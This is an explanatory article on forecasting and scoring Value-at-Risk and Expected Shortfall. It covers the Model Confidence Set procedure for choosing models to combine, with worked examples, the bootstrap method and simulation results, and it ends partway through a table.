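# Combining Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall forecasts from models selected by the Model Confidence Set

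## VaR, Expected Shortfall and how their forecasts are scored

Value-at-Risk (VaR) and Expected Shortfall (ES) are the two standard measures of how much a portfolio may lose on a bad day. VaR is the return that the portfolio will fall below with a small stated probability, usually 2.5% or 1%. ES is the average return on days when the return is at or below the VaR. Banks use both to calculate regulatory capital and manage risk. Forecasts of ES at the 2.5% level became common after Basel III, the international accord on bank capital, put new emphasis on that measure.

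A risk manager has to forecast both VaR and Expected Shortfall, and has dozens of models to choose from. Amendola, Candila and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall forecasts via the Model Confidence Set*, compared 32 models on nine stock market indices. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, used 90 on six indices. A model can forecast well in turbulent months and poorly in calm ones, so the ranking changes over time. Amendola and colleagues re-estimated every model daily and each day ran a statistical test on a moving window of 1,000 days to remove the models with significantly worse forecasts. On the Shanghai Composite index, between 2017 and mid-2022, the test removed every model at least once.

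Picking one model therefore assumes that it will keep performing well. The alternative is to drop the models that the Model Confidence Set test of Hansen, Lunde and Nason finds inferior and combine the forecasts of the rest. To do this, the risk manager first needs a way to score a pair of VaR and ES forecasts using only the return that followed.

### Definitions

Write r for tomorrow's return and τ for the risk level, the tail probability of interest. Given what the forecaster knows today,

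P(r ≤ VaR) = τ

ES = E[r | r ≤ VaR]

VaR is the τ-quantile of the return distribution, and ES is the mean of the returns at or below it. Losses are negative returns here, so at the usual risk levels both are negative and ES is the lower one. Some authors flip the sign so that losses are positive.

An exceedance is a day when the return is at or below the forecast VaR. In a year of 250 trading days, a correct VaR forecast produces about six exceedances at τ = 0.025 and only two or three at τ = 0.01. Most of the information about the tail comes from these few days.

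If returns followed a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the 2.5% VaR would be −1.96% and the ES −2.34%. Stock returns have fatter tails, which tends to push ES further below VaR. VaR alone does not measure this gap, so two portfolios can have the same VaR of −2% even if one loses 2.5% on average when its return falls below VaR and the other loses 10%. The risk of a portfolio as measured by ES is also never greater than the sum of the risks of its parts, which is not always true of VaR.

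### Three families of model

Parametric models start from volatility. In a GARCH model the variance h of the daily return follows a recursion such as

hₜ = ω + a·r²ₜ₋₁ + b·hₜ₋₁

so that a large move yesterday raises the variance forecast for today. The modeller then picks a distribution for the standardised returns, for instance a normal or a Student t, reads off its τ-quantile and multiplies it by √hₜ to get the VaR. ES comes from the same distribution. A wrong choice of distribution puts the tail in the wrong place day after day, even if the volatility forecast is good.

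Semi-parametric models skip the distribution and describe the quantile directly. The best-known are the CAViaR models (conditional autoregressive Value-at-Risk) of Engle and Manganelli, of which the simplest is

VaRₜ = β₀ + β₁·VaRₜ₋₁ + β₂·|rₜ₋₁|

This equation does not give ES on its own. *Forecasting Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Using a Semiparametric Approach* (Taylor, 2019) adds it. In the simplest version, ES is a constant multiple of VaR, and the modeller estimates the multiple together with the β's. *Semi-parametric dynamic asymmetric Laplace models for tail risk forecasting, incorporating realized measures* (Gerlach and Wang, 2020) extends the method to intraday data by replacing |rₜ₋₁| with a volatility measure computed from, say, five-minute returns, since the daily return can be small even when prices moved a lot during the day.

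The non-parametric family is historical simulation. The VaR forecast is the empirical τ-quantile of the last 100, 250 or 500 returns, and the ES forecast is the average of the returns beyond that quantile. The weakness is that, at τ = 0.025, a 100-day window has only two or three returns in the tail, while a 500-day window has about twelve but includes market conditions from two years ago.

### Strict consistency, and why VaR has a loss of its own

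The true VaR and ES remain unknown even after the return is observed. A fair comparison of forecasts therefore needs a strictly consistent loss function. A loss function assigns a penalty based on the forecast and the realised return. It is strictly consistent for a quantity if its expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true value of that quantity.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, used a simulation to show that scoring functions that are not consistent for the mean can rank uninformed forecasts above the true conditional mean. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset value 100,000 times. One knows the process and forecasts the true conditional mean, one always forecasts 5, and one always forecasts 0.05. Under squared error, which is strictly consistent for the mean, the informed forecaster has the lowest average loss, at 5.07, against 22.73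 for the constant 5 and 7.61 for the constant 0.05. But the constant 0.05 ranks first by a wide margin under absolute percentage error, and the constant 5 ranks first under relative error.

For VaR the standard choice is the quantile loss:

QL = (τ − 1{r ≤ VaR}) · (r − VaR)

where 1{r ≤ VaR} equals one on an exceedance and zero otherwise. At τ = 0.025, each unit by which the return lands above the VaR costs 0.025, and each unit by which it lands below costs 0.975. Raising the VaR forecast slightly changes the expected loss at the rate P(r ≤ VaR) − τ. The expected loss stops falling exactly where the probability of an exceedance is τ, which is the definition of VaR.

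ES has no strictly consistent loss. Gneiting proved this with a pair of distributions, and a small example shows how the argument works. Let portfolio A return 0 with probability 97.5%, −0.01 with probability 1.25% and −0.05 with probability 1.25%. Let portfolio B return −0.02 with probability 97.5% and −0.03 with probability 2.5%. The ES, which is the average over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, is −0.03 for both. If a strictly consistent loss existed, the forecast −0.03 would minimise the expected loss for A and for B. It would then also minimise the expected loss for a coin toss between them, which is the average of the two expected losses. But the worst 2.5% of outcomes under the coin toss consists of −0.05 a quarter of the time, −0.03 half the time and −0.02 a quarter of the time, so the true ES is −0.0325 and the forecast that minimises the loss is wrong.

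### Scoring the pair

The two portfolios have the same ES but different VaRs (−0.01 for A, −0.03 for B), which suggests scoring ES together with VaR. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, observed that once VaR is fixed, ES is only a conditional mean, and means are easy to score. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, then proved that strictly consistent losses exist for VaR and ES together, provided that the return distribution has a finite mean and a unique τ-quantile. The variance was already known to have no such loss of its own but to be scorable jointly with the mean. That case is simple because the mean and variance can be converted into the averages of r and r². Other researchers had conjectured that pairs without such a conversion could not be scored jointly, and the result for VaR and ES refuted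 them.

With v for the VaR forecast and e for the ES forecast, the losses of Fissler and Ziegel have the form

S = (1{r ≤ v} − τ)·G₁(v) − 1{r ≤ v}·G₁(r) + G₂(e)·(e − v + 1{r ≤ v}·(v − r)/τ) − H(e) + a(r)

Here G₁ is any nondecreasing function, H is strictly increasing and strictly convex, G₂ is the derivative of H, and a(r) does not depend on the forecasts. The loss multiplies G₂(e) by an expression in v, so the effect of one forecast on the loss depends on the other. No strictly consistent loss for the pair is the sum of a score for VaR and a score for ES, so a high total loss alone does not show which forecast was poor.

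The formula leaves the user to choose G₁ and H. Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, narrowed the choice with one requirement: the difference in loss between two models should not depend on the units of the returns. If VaR and ES are both negative, only one member of the class qualifies, apart from irrelevant shifts and rescalings. It has G₁ = 0 and H(e) = −log(−e), and they called it FZ0:

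FZ0 = 1{r ≤ VaR}·(r − VaR)/(τ·ES) + VaR/ES + log(−ES) − 1

The fraction with the indicator is the penalty for an exceedance. Its numerator and denominator are both negative, so the penalty is positive, and it grows with the distance by which the return fell below the VaR. Dividing by τ scales the penalty up, by a factor of forty at τ = 0.025, and dividing by ES makes it smaller when the ES forecast is more negative.

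VaR/ES lies between zero and one. For a given ES, a more cautious VaR raises this ratio, which counts as a penalty every day, whether or not there is an exceedance. A more pessimistic ES raises log(−ES), which also applies every day. Without these two terms, a forecaster could avoid any penalty by predicting extreme losses every day. The −1 is a constant, so it doesn't affect comparisons between forecasts.

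A short calculation shows why the correct pair wins. Collecting terms,

FZ0 = A/(−ES) + log(−ES) − 1, with A = 1{r ≤ VaR}·(v − r)/τ − v

where v is again the VaR forecast. For a given v, the expected loss is lowest when −ES equals the mean of A, and at that point it is the logarithm of the mean of A. The mean of A, in turn, equals the expected quantile loss divided by τ, minus the mean return. So the best v is the one that minimises the quantile loss, namely the true VaR, and there the mean of A is exactly minus the true ES. The lowest expected loss any forecaster can reach is log(−ES). It depends on how risky the market is, which is why an FZ0 value means little in isolation and only differences between models on the same days are worth looking at.

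### One day's loss in numbers

Take τ = 0.025, a VaR forecast of −0.02 and an ES forecast of −0.025. On an ordinary day, with no exceedance, the loss is

−0.02/−0.025 + log(0.025) − 1 = 0.8 − 3.69 − 1 ≈ −3.89

whatever the return happened to be. Suppose instead that the return is −0.03. It undershoots the VaR by 0.01, and the exceedance penalty is −0.01/(0.025 × −0.025) = 16. The loss jumps to about 12.1.

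If returns are measured in per cent, the VaR and ES forecasts become −2 and −2.5, and the return on the bad day becomes −3. Both fractions keep their values, 0.8 and 16, because the factor of 100 cancels. Only the logarithm changes, from log 0.025 to log 2.5, so the ordinary day scores 0.72 and the bad day 16.7. Every model's loss rises by the same amount, log 100 ≈ 4.61, so the differences between models don't change. For example, a second model with a VaR of −0.025 and an ES of −0.03 scores −3.67 on an ordinary day in decimals and 0.93 in per cent, which is 0.22 worse than the first model in both units.

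The same rival model scores about 2.99 on the day of the −0.03 return, which is 9.1 better than the first model. This cancels the advantage the first model gained over about 42 quiet days, so average losses over a few months can depend on a single return.

### The asymmetric Laplace loss

Much of the literature uses a loss that is closely related to FZ0 and comes from quantile regression, the negative log-likelihood of the asymmetric Laplace distribution. This distribution is a two-sided exponential with a different slope on each side of its peak, and maximising its likelihood gives the same VaR estimate as minimising the quantile loss. Taylor linked the distribution's scale parameter to ES and showed that, if returns have mean zero, the negative log-likelihood belongs to the Fissler-Ziegel class.

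As Taylor and Wang write it, the asymmetric Laplace loss is FZ0 plus the constant 1 − log(1 − τ), about 1.025 at τ = 0.025, so the two rank any set of models identically. The full likelihood has one more term, −r/ES, which averages zero only if the mean return is zero. This term has little effect for daily data. With the S&P 500's mean return of 0.0186% in their sample, it changes the difference in average loss between ES forecasts of −2.5% and −3% by about 0.001.

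None of this requires returns to follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, and they do not. The likelihood is useful for scoring forecasts even though it describes the tail of returns poorly. Giri and Zheng (2026), in *Expected Shortfall under the Asymmetric Laplace Working Likelihood in Bayesian Quantile Regression*, fitted the distribution to ten years of daily returns on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, at τ = 0.05. The VaR estimate was −0.0174, almost equal to the historical value, but the ES implied by the fitted distribution was −0.0189, compared with a historical −0.0281. With τ fixed, a single scale parameter has to describe both sides of the distribution, and for SPY 65% of that parameter's value came from returns above the VaR. Taylor's method avoids this problem because it takes the mean return from the data rather than from the fitted distribution.

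### Ranking is not the same as checking

Banks have traditionally judged risk models by backtests, which check whether a model's forecasts are compatible with the returns that followed, for instance whether exceedances occurred at the predicted rate. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, argued that backtests cannot distinguish a good model from a better one. In their simulation, the mean return changes daily. One forecaster knows today's mean, while the other ignores it and uses the long-run distribution. Over 250 days, traditional backtests tended to accept the second forecaster, whose exceedances occur at the right rate in the long run. Comparing the forecasters' average values of a strictly consistent loss function showed the difference, because such a function favours the forecaster with more information.

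Strict consistency guarantees that the correct forecast ranks first, but in practice no model is correct. Bauer (2024), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts with the Model Confidence Set*, cites Patton's result that two strictly consistent losses can rank models differently when all the models are wrong in some way. In what follows, "best" means best under FZ0, and the Model Confidence Set might retain different models under another strictly consistent loss.

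### What combining means

Combining forecasts replaces the separate pairs with one pair, usually a weighted average of the VaR forecasts and a weighted average of the ES forecasts. Taylor and Wang compare this to holding a portfolio, which spreads the risk of picking a poor forecast. The two forecasts from the worked example show the effect. Each of the last two columns gives the mean FZ0 loss over 40 days with one exceedance, the rate that τ = 0.025 implies.

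| Forecast | VaR | ES | Bad return is −0.03 | Bad return is −0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | −0.020 | −0.025 | −3.489 | −3.689 |
| Rival | −0.025 | −0.030 | −3.507 | −3.673 |
| Simple average | −0.0225 | −0.0275 | −3.503 | −3.684 |

A lower score is better. The rival model scores best if the one bad return is −0.03, and the first model scores best if it is −0.025. The average comes a close second in both cases, and the risk manager does not have to guess the size of the loss in advance. An average can also score better than every model in it when the models err in opposite directions.

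Combining forecasts requires choosing which models to include and how to weight them, and each choice affects the other. In an equally weighted pool, a poor model pulls the average towards its own errors. Weights estimated from past losses can reduce its influence, but a scheme with separate weights for VaR and ES needs two per model, or 64 for a pool of 32. Amendola and colleagues warn that fitting so many weights is difficult, partly because the results are sensitive to the starting values. Removing weak models first leaves fewer weights to estimate but may discard a model that would have been useful later.

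## How the Model Confidence Set procedure selects models

A risk manager can rank models by their average FZ0 loss, but a window of 1,000 days has only about 25 exceedances at τ = 0.025, so a small difference between models may be due to chance. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010, published in Econometrica in 2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, proposed replacing the single top-ranked model with a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability. Like a confidence interval for a parameter, the set is larger when the data contain less information about which model is best.

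### Loss differentials and the best models

Let Lᵢₜ be the loss of model i on day t. The loss differential between models i and j is

dᵢⱼₜ = Lᵢₜ − Lⱼₜ

and μᵢⱼ is its expected value. A negative μᵢⱼ means that model i is better than model j. The set of truly best models, M*, contains every model that no other model beats:

M* = {i : μᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every j in the model universe}

M* has one member, or several with the same expected loss. Since nobody observes expected losses, the procedure works towards M* by testing the hypothesis of equal predictive ability on a set M of models:

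H₀: μᵢⱼ = 0 for all i and j in M

This hypothesis is true for M* and false for any set that contains both a best model and an inferior one. "Best" means best within the model universe, so if all 32 candidates forecast badly, M* contains the least bad of them.

These definitions require μᵢⱼ to stay the same from day to day. Hansen and colleagues assume that the loss differentials are strictly stationary (their joint distribution does not change over time), that the dependence between distant days fades quickly enough, and that extreme values are not too frequent. The losses themselves need not be stationary. This helps with FZ0 because even a perfect forecaster's expected loss, log(−ES), rises in every crisis, and subtracting one model's loss from another's removes much of this common movement.

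Subtracting one model's loss from another's does not help when the models' ranking changes between turbulent and calm months. The loss differentials can still be stationary if the two kinds of month alternate in a stable way. But μᵢⱼ is then an average over both, so the model that performs best on average may not be the best one for tomorrow.

Re-estimating a model's parameters on an ever longer sample makes its forecasts more precise over time, so the loss differentials are unlikely to be stationary. In their application, Hansen and colleagues instead used a rolling window with a fixed number of observations. They also advise caution when one model is a special case of another, because the usual large-sample distribution may not apply.

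### Test, remove the worst, repeat

The procedure starts with the whole model universe and a significance level α.

1. Test the hypothesis of equal predictive ability on the current set at level α.
2. If the test does not reject, stop and keep the current set.
3. If the test rejects, remove the model that the elimination rule identifies as the worst, and return to step 1 with the same α.

Bernardi and Catania (2014), in *The Model Confidence Set package for R*, called the surviving models the superior set, or SSM.

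The test compares average losses with their sampling error. Let d̄ᵢⱼ be the average of dᵢⱼₜ over the n days of the sample, and let d̄ᵢ be model i's average loss minus the average loss of all models in the current set. Dividing each by its estimated standard error (se) gives

tᵢⱼ = d̄ᵢⱼ / se(d̄ᵢⱼ) and tᵢ = d̄ᵢ / se(d̄ᵢ)

Hansen and colleagues offer two test statistics:

T-max = the largest tᵢ in the set

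T-R = the largest |tᵢⱼ| over all pairs in the set

The T-max statistic compares each model with the average, and the procedure removes the model with the largest tᵢ. The T-R statistic compares each model with every other, which means 496 pairs for 32 models. The procedure then takes the pair with the largest t-statistic and removes the model with the higher loss.

Suppose three models have the following results.

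| Model | Average FZ0 loss | Excess over the average (d̄ᵢ) | Standard error | tᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.520 | −0.037 | 0.018 | −2.04 |
| B | −3.470 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 2.22 |
| C | −3.460 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 1.17 |

T-max is 2.22, and the elimination rule picks B, although C has the higher average loss. C's relative performance varies so much that its excess loss of 0.023 could easily be due to chance, while B was slightly but consistently worse than average. T-R leads to the same choice because these standard errors imply a t-statistic of 2.80 for B against A and 1.60 for C against A.

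If the t-statistics are roughly normal, the p-value of the T-max test is at most 3 × 0.013 ≈ 0.04, so at α = 0.10 the procedure removes B. It then tests A against C, finds a p-value of about 0.11 and stops. The SSM therefore contains the models with the lowest and the highest average loss.

*Choosing the Best Volatility Models* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2003), a forerunner of the main paper, reports a similar result with real data, comparing 55 volatility models on 802 days of data for the S&P 500 fund SPY. At α = 0.10, NAGARCH(2,2) survived and the ordinary GARCH(1,1) did not, even though NAGARCH(2,2) had a higher mean squared error (2.012, compared with 1.703 for GARCH(1,1) and 1.527 for the best model). The correlation between NAGARCH(2,2)'s loss and the average loss was 0.964, while for most models it was above 0.99, so the estimate of its relative performance was much noisier. Under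 absolute error, which is less sensitive to a few large misses, only one model survived.

### Why the test and the rule must match

A rejection shows that the models in the set are not all equally good, but it justifies removing a particular model only if it is also evidence against that model. A test that adds up all the squared differences can reject because many small differences accumulate, even if no single model is clearly worse. Hansen and colleagues compare this to a regression in which an F-test rejects the hypothesis that all coefficients are zero even though no individual t-statistic is significant.

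They therefore require the test and the rule to be coherent, which means that the probability that the test rejects and the rule removes a truly best model must be no higher than the probability that the test would reject if all models were equally good. T-max and T-R meet this requirement because the statistic that triggers the rejection belongs to the model that the rule removes. A best model's expected loss is never above the average of the set, so its t-statistic is less likely to exceed the critical value than if all models were equally good.

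The 2003 paper shows what can go wrong otherwise. Hansen and colleagues used T-R and a "semi-quadratic" statistic, the sum of the squared tᵢⱼ, and in both cases removed the model with the largest tᵢ. In one simulation, they generated independent losses for 100 models over 250 days. Fifty models were equally good, and the other 50 were worse by 0.19 standard deviations of the daily loss. At α = 0.10, all 50 of the best models should survive in at least 90% of the runs. They did in 91% with T-R, but in only 44% with the semi-quadratic statistic.

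### The block bootstrap

To judge whether a T-max of 2.22 is large, one needs to know how T-max varies when all models are equally good. This distribution depends on the correlations between the models' losses, so there is no standard table for it. Estimating all the correlations directly is unreliable with many models, since 90 models have 4,005 of them. The bootstrap avoids this by resampling the observed losses. The *Appendix* to the main paper (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2010) gives the steps for T-max:

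1. Choose a block length l. Pick one of the n days at random and take it together with the l − 1 days that follow, continuing from the first day if the block runs past the end of the sample. Add more blocks in the same way until the new sample has n days.
2. Repeat this B times and save the lists of days. Every model and every round of the procedure uses the same lists.
3. For each model and each resample, compute the average loss over the resampled days and subtract the model's average loss in the original sample.
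4. In each resample, subtract from these numbers their mean across the models still in the set. For each model, the average square of the results over the B resamples estimates the variance of d̄ᵢ. Use it to compute tᵢ and T-max.
5. Divide the results of step 4 by the models' standard errors, and record the largest value in each resample. These B maxima approximate the distribution of T-max when all models are equally good.
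6. The p-value is the share of the B maxima that are at least as large as the actual T-max. If it is below α, remove the model with the largest tᵢ and return to step 4.

The subtraction in step 3 centres every model's resampled losses on zero, which imposes the hypothesis of equal predictive ability. Each resampled day includes the losses of all models on that day, which preserves the correlations between models. Drawing blocks instead of single days also preserves the dependence between neighbouring days, such as a run of volatile ones. Later rounds reuse the stored averages, so no new samples are needed.

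Two misprints in the papers could mislead anyone programming the procedure from them. The appendix reverses the inequality in the p-value, and Bernardi and Catania's formula for the T-max elimination rule divides by the variance instead of the standard error.

The right block length depends on how persistent the loss differentials are, which is hard to estimate when there are many models. Hansen and colleagues suggest trying several lengths and checking that the result does not change much. In their application to monthly forecasts of US inflation, they tried 6, 9 and 12 months. Most p-values changed little, but for one forecast based on interest rates the p-values were 0.029, 0.085 and 0.161. At α = 0.10, that forecast stays in the confidence set only with 12-month blocks.

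Bernardi and Catania's R package chooses the block length automatically. It fits an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values, to each pairwise loss differential and sets the block length to the largest number of significant coefficients in any of these fits. Catania's (2026) manual for the October 2026 version, *Model Confidence Set Procedure*, lists the other defaults as the T-max statistic, α = 0.15, 1,000 resamples and a minimum block length of three. Blocks in this version do not wrap around the end of the sample.

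An older help page, R Documentation's *MCSprocedure*, gives a default of 5,000 resamples. A p-value near 0.15 has a simulation error of about 0.011 with 1,000 resamples and 0.005 with 5,000. A model close to the threshold can therefore enter or leave the SSM just because the random draws changed. When a training MCS runs every day, some of the turnover in the pool comes from this simulation error rather than from the market.

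The package includes the quantile loss for VaR but not the FZ0 loss. Users can supply any matrix of losses, however, and *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026) used the package with daily FZ0 losses, the T-R statistic and 5,000 resamples.

### What the procedure guarantees

In their main theorem, Hansen and colleagues show that, as the number of days grows, the limiting probability that the SSM contains all of M* is at least 1 − α, and the probability that any given inferior model survives goes to zero.

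The proof needs three conditions, all of which have to hold only in the limit:

- The test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α.
- The test rejects a false hypothesis with probability one.
- The elimination rule does not pick a best model while the set still contains an inferior one.

Just before the procedure first removes a best model, the current set contains all of M*. If the set also contains an inferior model, the probability of removing a best model tends to zero by the third condition. If it contains only M*, the hypothesis of equal predictive ability is true, and the test rejects it with probability at most α. The total probability of removing a best model is therefore at most α in the limit. The second part of the theorem follows because, as long as an inferior model remains alongside M*, the test keeps rejecting and the rule keeps removing inferior models.

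Running many tests does not raise the probability of losing a best model above α. Reducing 32 models to one takes 31 tests, and 31 independent tests of true hypotheses at the 5% level would produce at least one false rejection 80% of the time. But while inferior models remain in the set, the hypothesis is false and rejecting it is correct. The first true hypothesis the procedure reaches is the one for M*. If the test does not reject it, the procedure stops. If the test does reject it, a best model is lost, but α already accounts for this probability. Later tests may remove more of the best models, but they cannot raise the probability that at least one is lost.

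The result is stronger if there is a single best model. The probability that the SSM contains only that model then goes to one for any α, because the procedure never removes the last model left once the inferior ones are gone.

*Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) identifies a gap in the proofs. The three conditions apply to fixed sets of models, but the sets that the procedure tests depend on the data, because the same losses determined the earlier removals. The paper concludes that the proofs need stronger assumptions. The main theorem still holds for a fixed number of models, because the procedure can test only finitely many sets, and if the probability of a mistake vanishes for each set, the total vanishes too. The objection is more serious for a second theorem, in which Hansen and colleagues use coherency to extend the guarantee to finite samples. There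 the probabilities do not vanish, and their sum across sets may exceed α.

The guarantee also applies only to a single run on a single sample. If a risk manager runs a training MCS every day, the probability that the set contains the best models on every day of a year can be much lower than 1 − α. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) develops an alternative for people who reassess their models as new data arrive. Its guarantees do not depend on large samples, and it needs no bootstrap.

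### MCS p-values

To avoid running the procedure separately for each α, Hansen and colleagues continue removing models until one is left and give every model an MCS p-value. A model's MCS p-value is the highest p-value among the tests up to and including the one that removes it. The last model gets a value of 1 because it is always as good as itself. The next table shows the test p-values from their example and adds the outcome at three significance levels.

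| Order of removal | p-value of the test | MCS p-value | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | out | out | out |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | out | out | out |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | out | out | out |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | out | out | out |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | in | out | out |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.07 | in | out | out |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.11 | in | in | out |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | in | in | in |
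| Last | 1.00 | 1.00 | in | in | in |

At α = 0.05, the first four tests reject. The fifth has a p-value of 0.07, so the procedure stops and keeps the fifth model. It also keeps the sixth model, whose test has a p-value of 0.04, because it never reaches that test. This is why the sixth model's MCS p-value is 0.07. At α = 0.10, the procedure removes six models and stops at the seventh test. At α = 0.25, it removes seven and keeps the eighth, since the test rejects only when the p-value is strictly below α.

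A model thus belongs to the SSM exactly when its MCS p-value is at least α. These p-values never decrease from one removed model to the next, so raising α can remove models from the SSM but never add any. One run is enough to compare several significance levels, but the choice of α for pooling forecasts depends on the accuracy of the resulting combinations.

### What it means to be in the set

The probability 1 − α describes the procedure as a whole, in that over many samples the SSM would contain all the best models at least that often. An MCS p-value is not the probability that a particular model is among the best, though *Deep Learning Enhanced Multivariate GARCH* (2025) describes it that way. In a worked example, Bernardi and Catania compared the 1% VaR forecasts of 40 GARCH-type models on a North American stock index over 2,000 days. At α = 0.20, 31 models survived, and 18 of them had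 an MCS p-value of 1.0000. If these values were probabilities, all 18 models would almost certainly be tied for best.

The surviving models may not be equally good, because the procedure may stop only because the data contain too little information to eliminate more of them. Hansen and colleagues applied the procedure at α = 0.25 to 19 forecasts of US consumer price inflation. Seven survived for 1970–1983, when inflation was volatile, and 18 for 1984–1996, when it was calm. The root mean squared errors of those 18 ranged from 1.207 to 1.704.

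When the procedure selects models for a combination, it therefore provides statistical evidence against those it removes but no comparable evidence in favour of those it keeps. Hansen and colleagues suggested combining the surviving models in 2003. They considered equal weights reasonable if there are too many survivors to estimate the correlations between their forecasts, because the test had found no significant differences among the models. They also proposed adding the combination to the candidates and running the procedure again. If the combination is better than its members, it should be the only survivor. An evaluation MCS uses the same idea to compare combinations with individual models.

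### Pairwise tests and tests against a benchmark

Diebold and Mariano use the statistic tᵢⱼ to compare two forecasts. It works well for a single pair chosen in advance, but testing all 496 pairs among 32 equally good models at the 5% level would produce about 25 false rejections. Pairwise results can also leave the choice of model unclear. In the three-model example, B is significantly worse than A, but C is not significantly different from either.

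One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. It ignores the correlations between the comparisons, so it tends to be too cautious when the models are similar. The 2003 paper also reports a very poor simulation result for it, which is suspect. With ten models, half of them worse by 1.26 standard deviations of the daily loss, the Bonferroni version never found the correct set, while the bootstrap version of T-R found it 89% of the time. But a gap that large over 250 days implies pairwise t-statistics of about 14, far above the Bonferroni critical value of roughly 3.1, so a correctly programmed test should almost always have detected it.

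Other tests, such as White's reality check and Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, assess whether any model is significantly better than a chosen benchmark. That suits a bank deciding whether to replace its current system, but it is less useful for choosing which models to combine. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, at least one model beats the benchmark, but the result doesn't show which models are best. If it doesn't reject, other models may be just as good as the benchmark.

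The MCS procedure needs no benchmark. The bank can still use it to assess its current system, because a system outside the SSM is significantly worse than the alternatives. A risk manager could instead use each model as the benchmark in turn and keep those that no alternative significantly beats. But with 32 models, limiting the overall error to 10% would require a level of about 0.3% for each test, which makes inferior models hard to detect.

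### How well it works in simulations

Hansen and colleagues tested the T-max version on simulated losses with known expected values. In the first design, the expected losses of 10, 40 or 100 models were evenly spaced between the best and the worst. For each setting, they drew 2,500 samples of 250 days, with 1,000 bootstrap resamples, blocks of two days and α = 0.10. The table gives the average number of models, out of 100, that remained in the confidence set when the variance of the losses was constant. The gap between the best and the worst model is in standard deviations of the daily loss.

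| Gap between best and worst | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| 0.32 | 59.9 | 43.9 | 32.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.63 | 32.3 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 1.26 | 17.0 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| 2.53 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The procedure separates models much more easily when their losses are correlated. If two models have similar losses every day, their differential varies little, and even a small average gap stands out. This helps in risk forecasting, where all the models respond to the same returns. Volatility that changed over time also helped. When the gap was 0.63 and losses were uncorrelated, strongly varying volatility reduced the average number of surviving models from 32.3 to 20.7.

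When there was a single best model, the procedure kept it in at least 96.9% of the samples, well above the required 90%. The procedure did slightly worse when all models were equally good. With constant variance, it kept all of them in 87.0% to 89.8% of the samples, slightly below 90% in all twelve settings.

Even when the procedure keeps all the best models, it usually keeps some inferior ones too. In one of the 2003 simulations, half of 100 models were worse than the rest by 0.32 standard deviations. At α = 0.10, T-R kept all 50 best models in 90% of the samples but identified the exact set in 11%. On average, 91% of the surviving models were among the best, so a pool built from them would have included a few inferior models.

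The second design in the main paper shows how much data the procedure needs. It had ten models, of which one, two or five were best and the rest were worse by 0.2 standard deviations. Removing all the inferior models took about 800 observations, or more than three years of trading days, when one model was best, and about 500 when two or five were best. These losses were normally distributed, whereas FZ0 losses depend heavily on a few exceedances, which makes tail-risk models harder to tell apart.

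## How well the test separates tail-risk models

Bauer measured how hard it is to tell tail-risk models apart by running the Model Confidence Set procedure on simulated returns, for which the true VaR and ES can be calculated. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) extended the study with tests that compare two models at a time.

### Simulated returns and five models

The simulated return on day t is σₜ·zₜ, where the variance follows

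σ²ₜ = 0.04 + 0.03·r²ₜ₋₁ + 0.10·1{rₜ₋₁ < 0}·r²ₜ₋₁ + 0.90·σ²ₜ₋₁

This is a GARCH model with an extra term that makes volatility rise more after a fall in prices than after a gain of the same size. The parameters are close to estimates from baskets of US stocks between 1987 and 2009. The shocks zₜ follow a Student t distribution scaled to a variance of one, with 3, 7 or 12 degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails. The figures below are for three degrees of freedom unless stated otherwise.

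The test compares five models, one of which is correct. The last two columns show how much each model's expected joint loss for VaR and ES exceeds the correct model's.

| Model | Error | Excess loss, τ = 1% | Excess loss, τ = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGARCH-t | None | 0 | 0 |
| GARCH-t | Ignores the extra effect of falls | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| TGARCH-n | Assumes normal tails | 0.119 | 0.030 |
| GARCH-n | Makes both errors | 0.127 | 0.040 |
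| Constant variance | Forecasts the same volatility every day | 0.248 | 0.223 |

The joint loss here is the asymmetric Laplace loss, which differs from FZ0 only by a constant. All models have fixed parameters, so the gaps between them come from misspecification rather than estimation error.

Bauer drew 2,500 samples for each setting and ran the procedure with the T-max statistic, 5,000 bootstrap resamples and α = 0.25. The samples ranged in length from 63 days (one quarter) to 2,500 days (ten years). Bauer chose the high α because even a test of two models rarely detects a difference at the conventional 5% level.

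### Potency and power

Potency is the share of samples in which the SSM contains the best model. Power is measured by the average number of models that remain in the SSM, so a lower number means more power. A perfect test would have a potency of 100% and leave one model. Each cell in the next table shows the potency in per cent, followed by the average number of the five models that remain.

| τ and loss | 63 days | 126 | 251 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
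|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, quantile | 50.4 / 3.0 | 68.9 / 3.6 | 78.4 / 3.9 | 84.6 / 3.9 | 90.5 / 3.8 | 96.4 / 3.5 |
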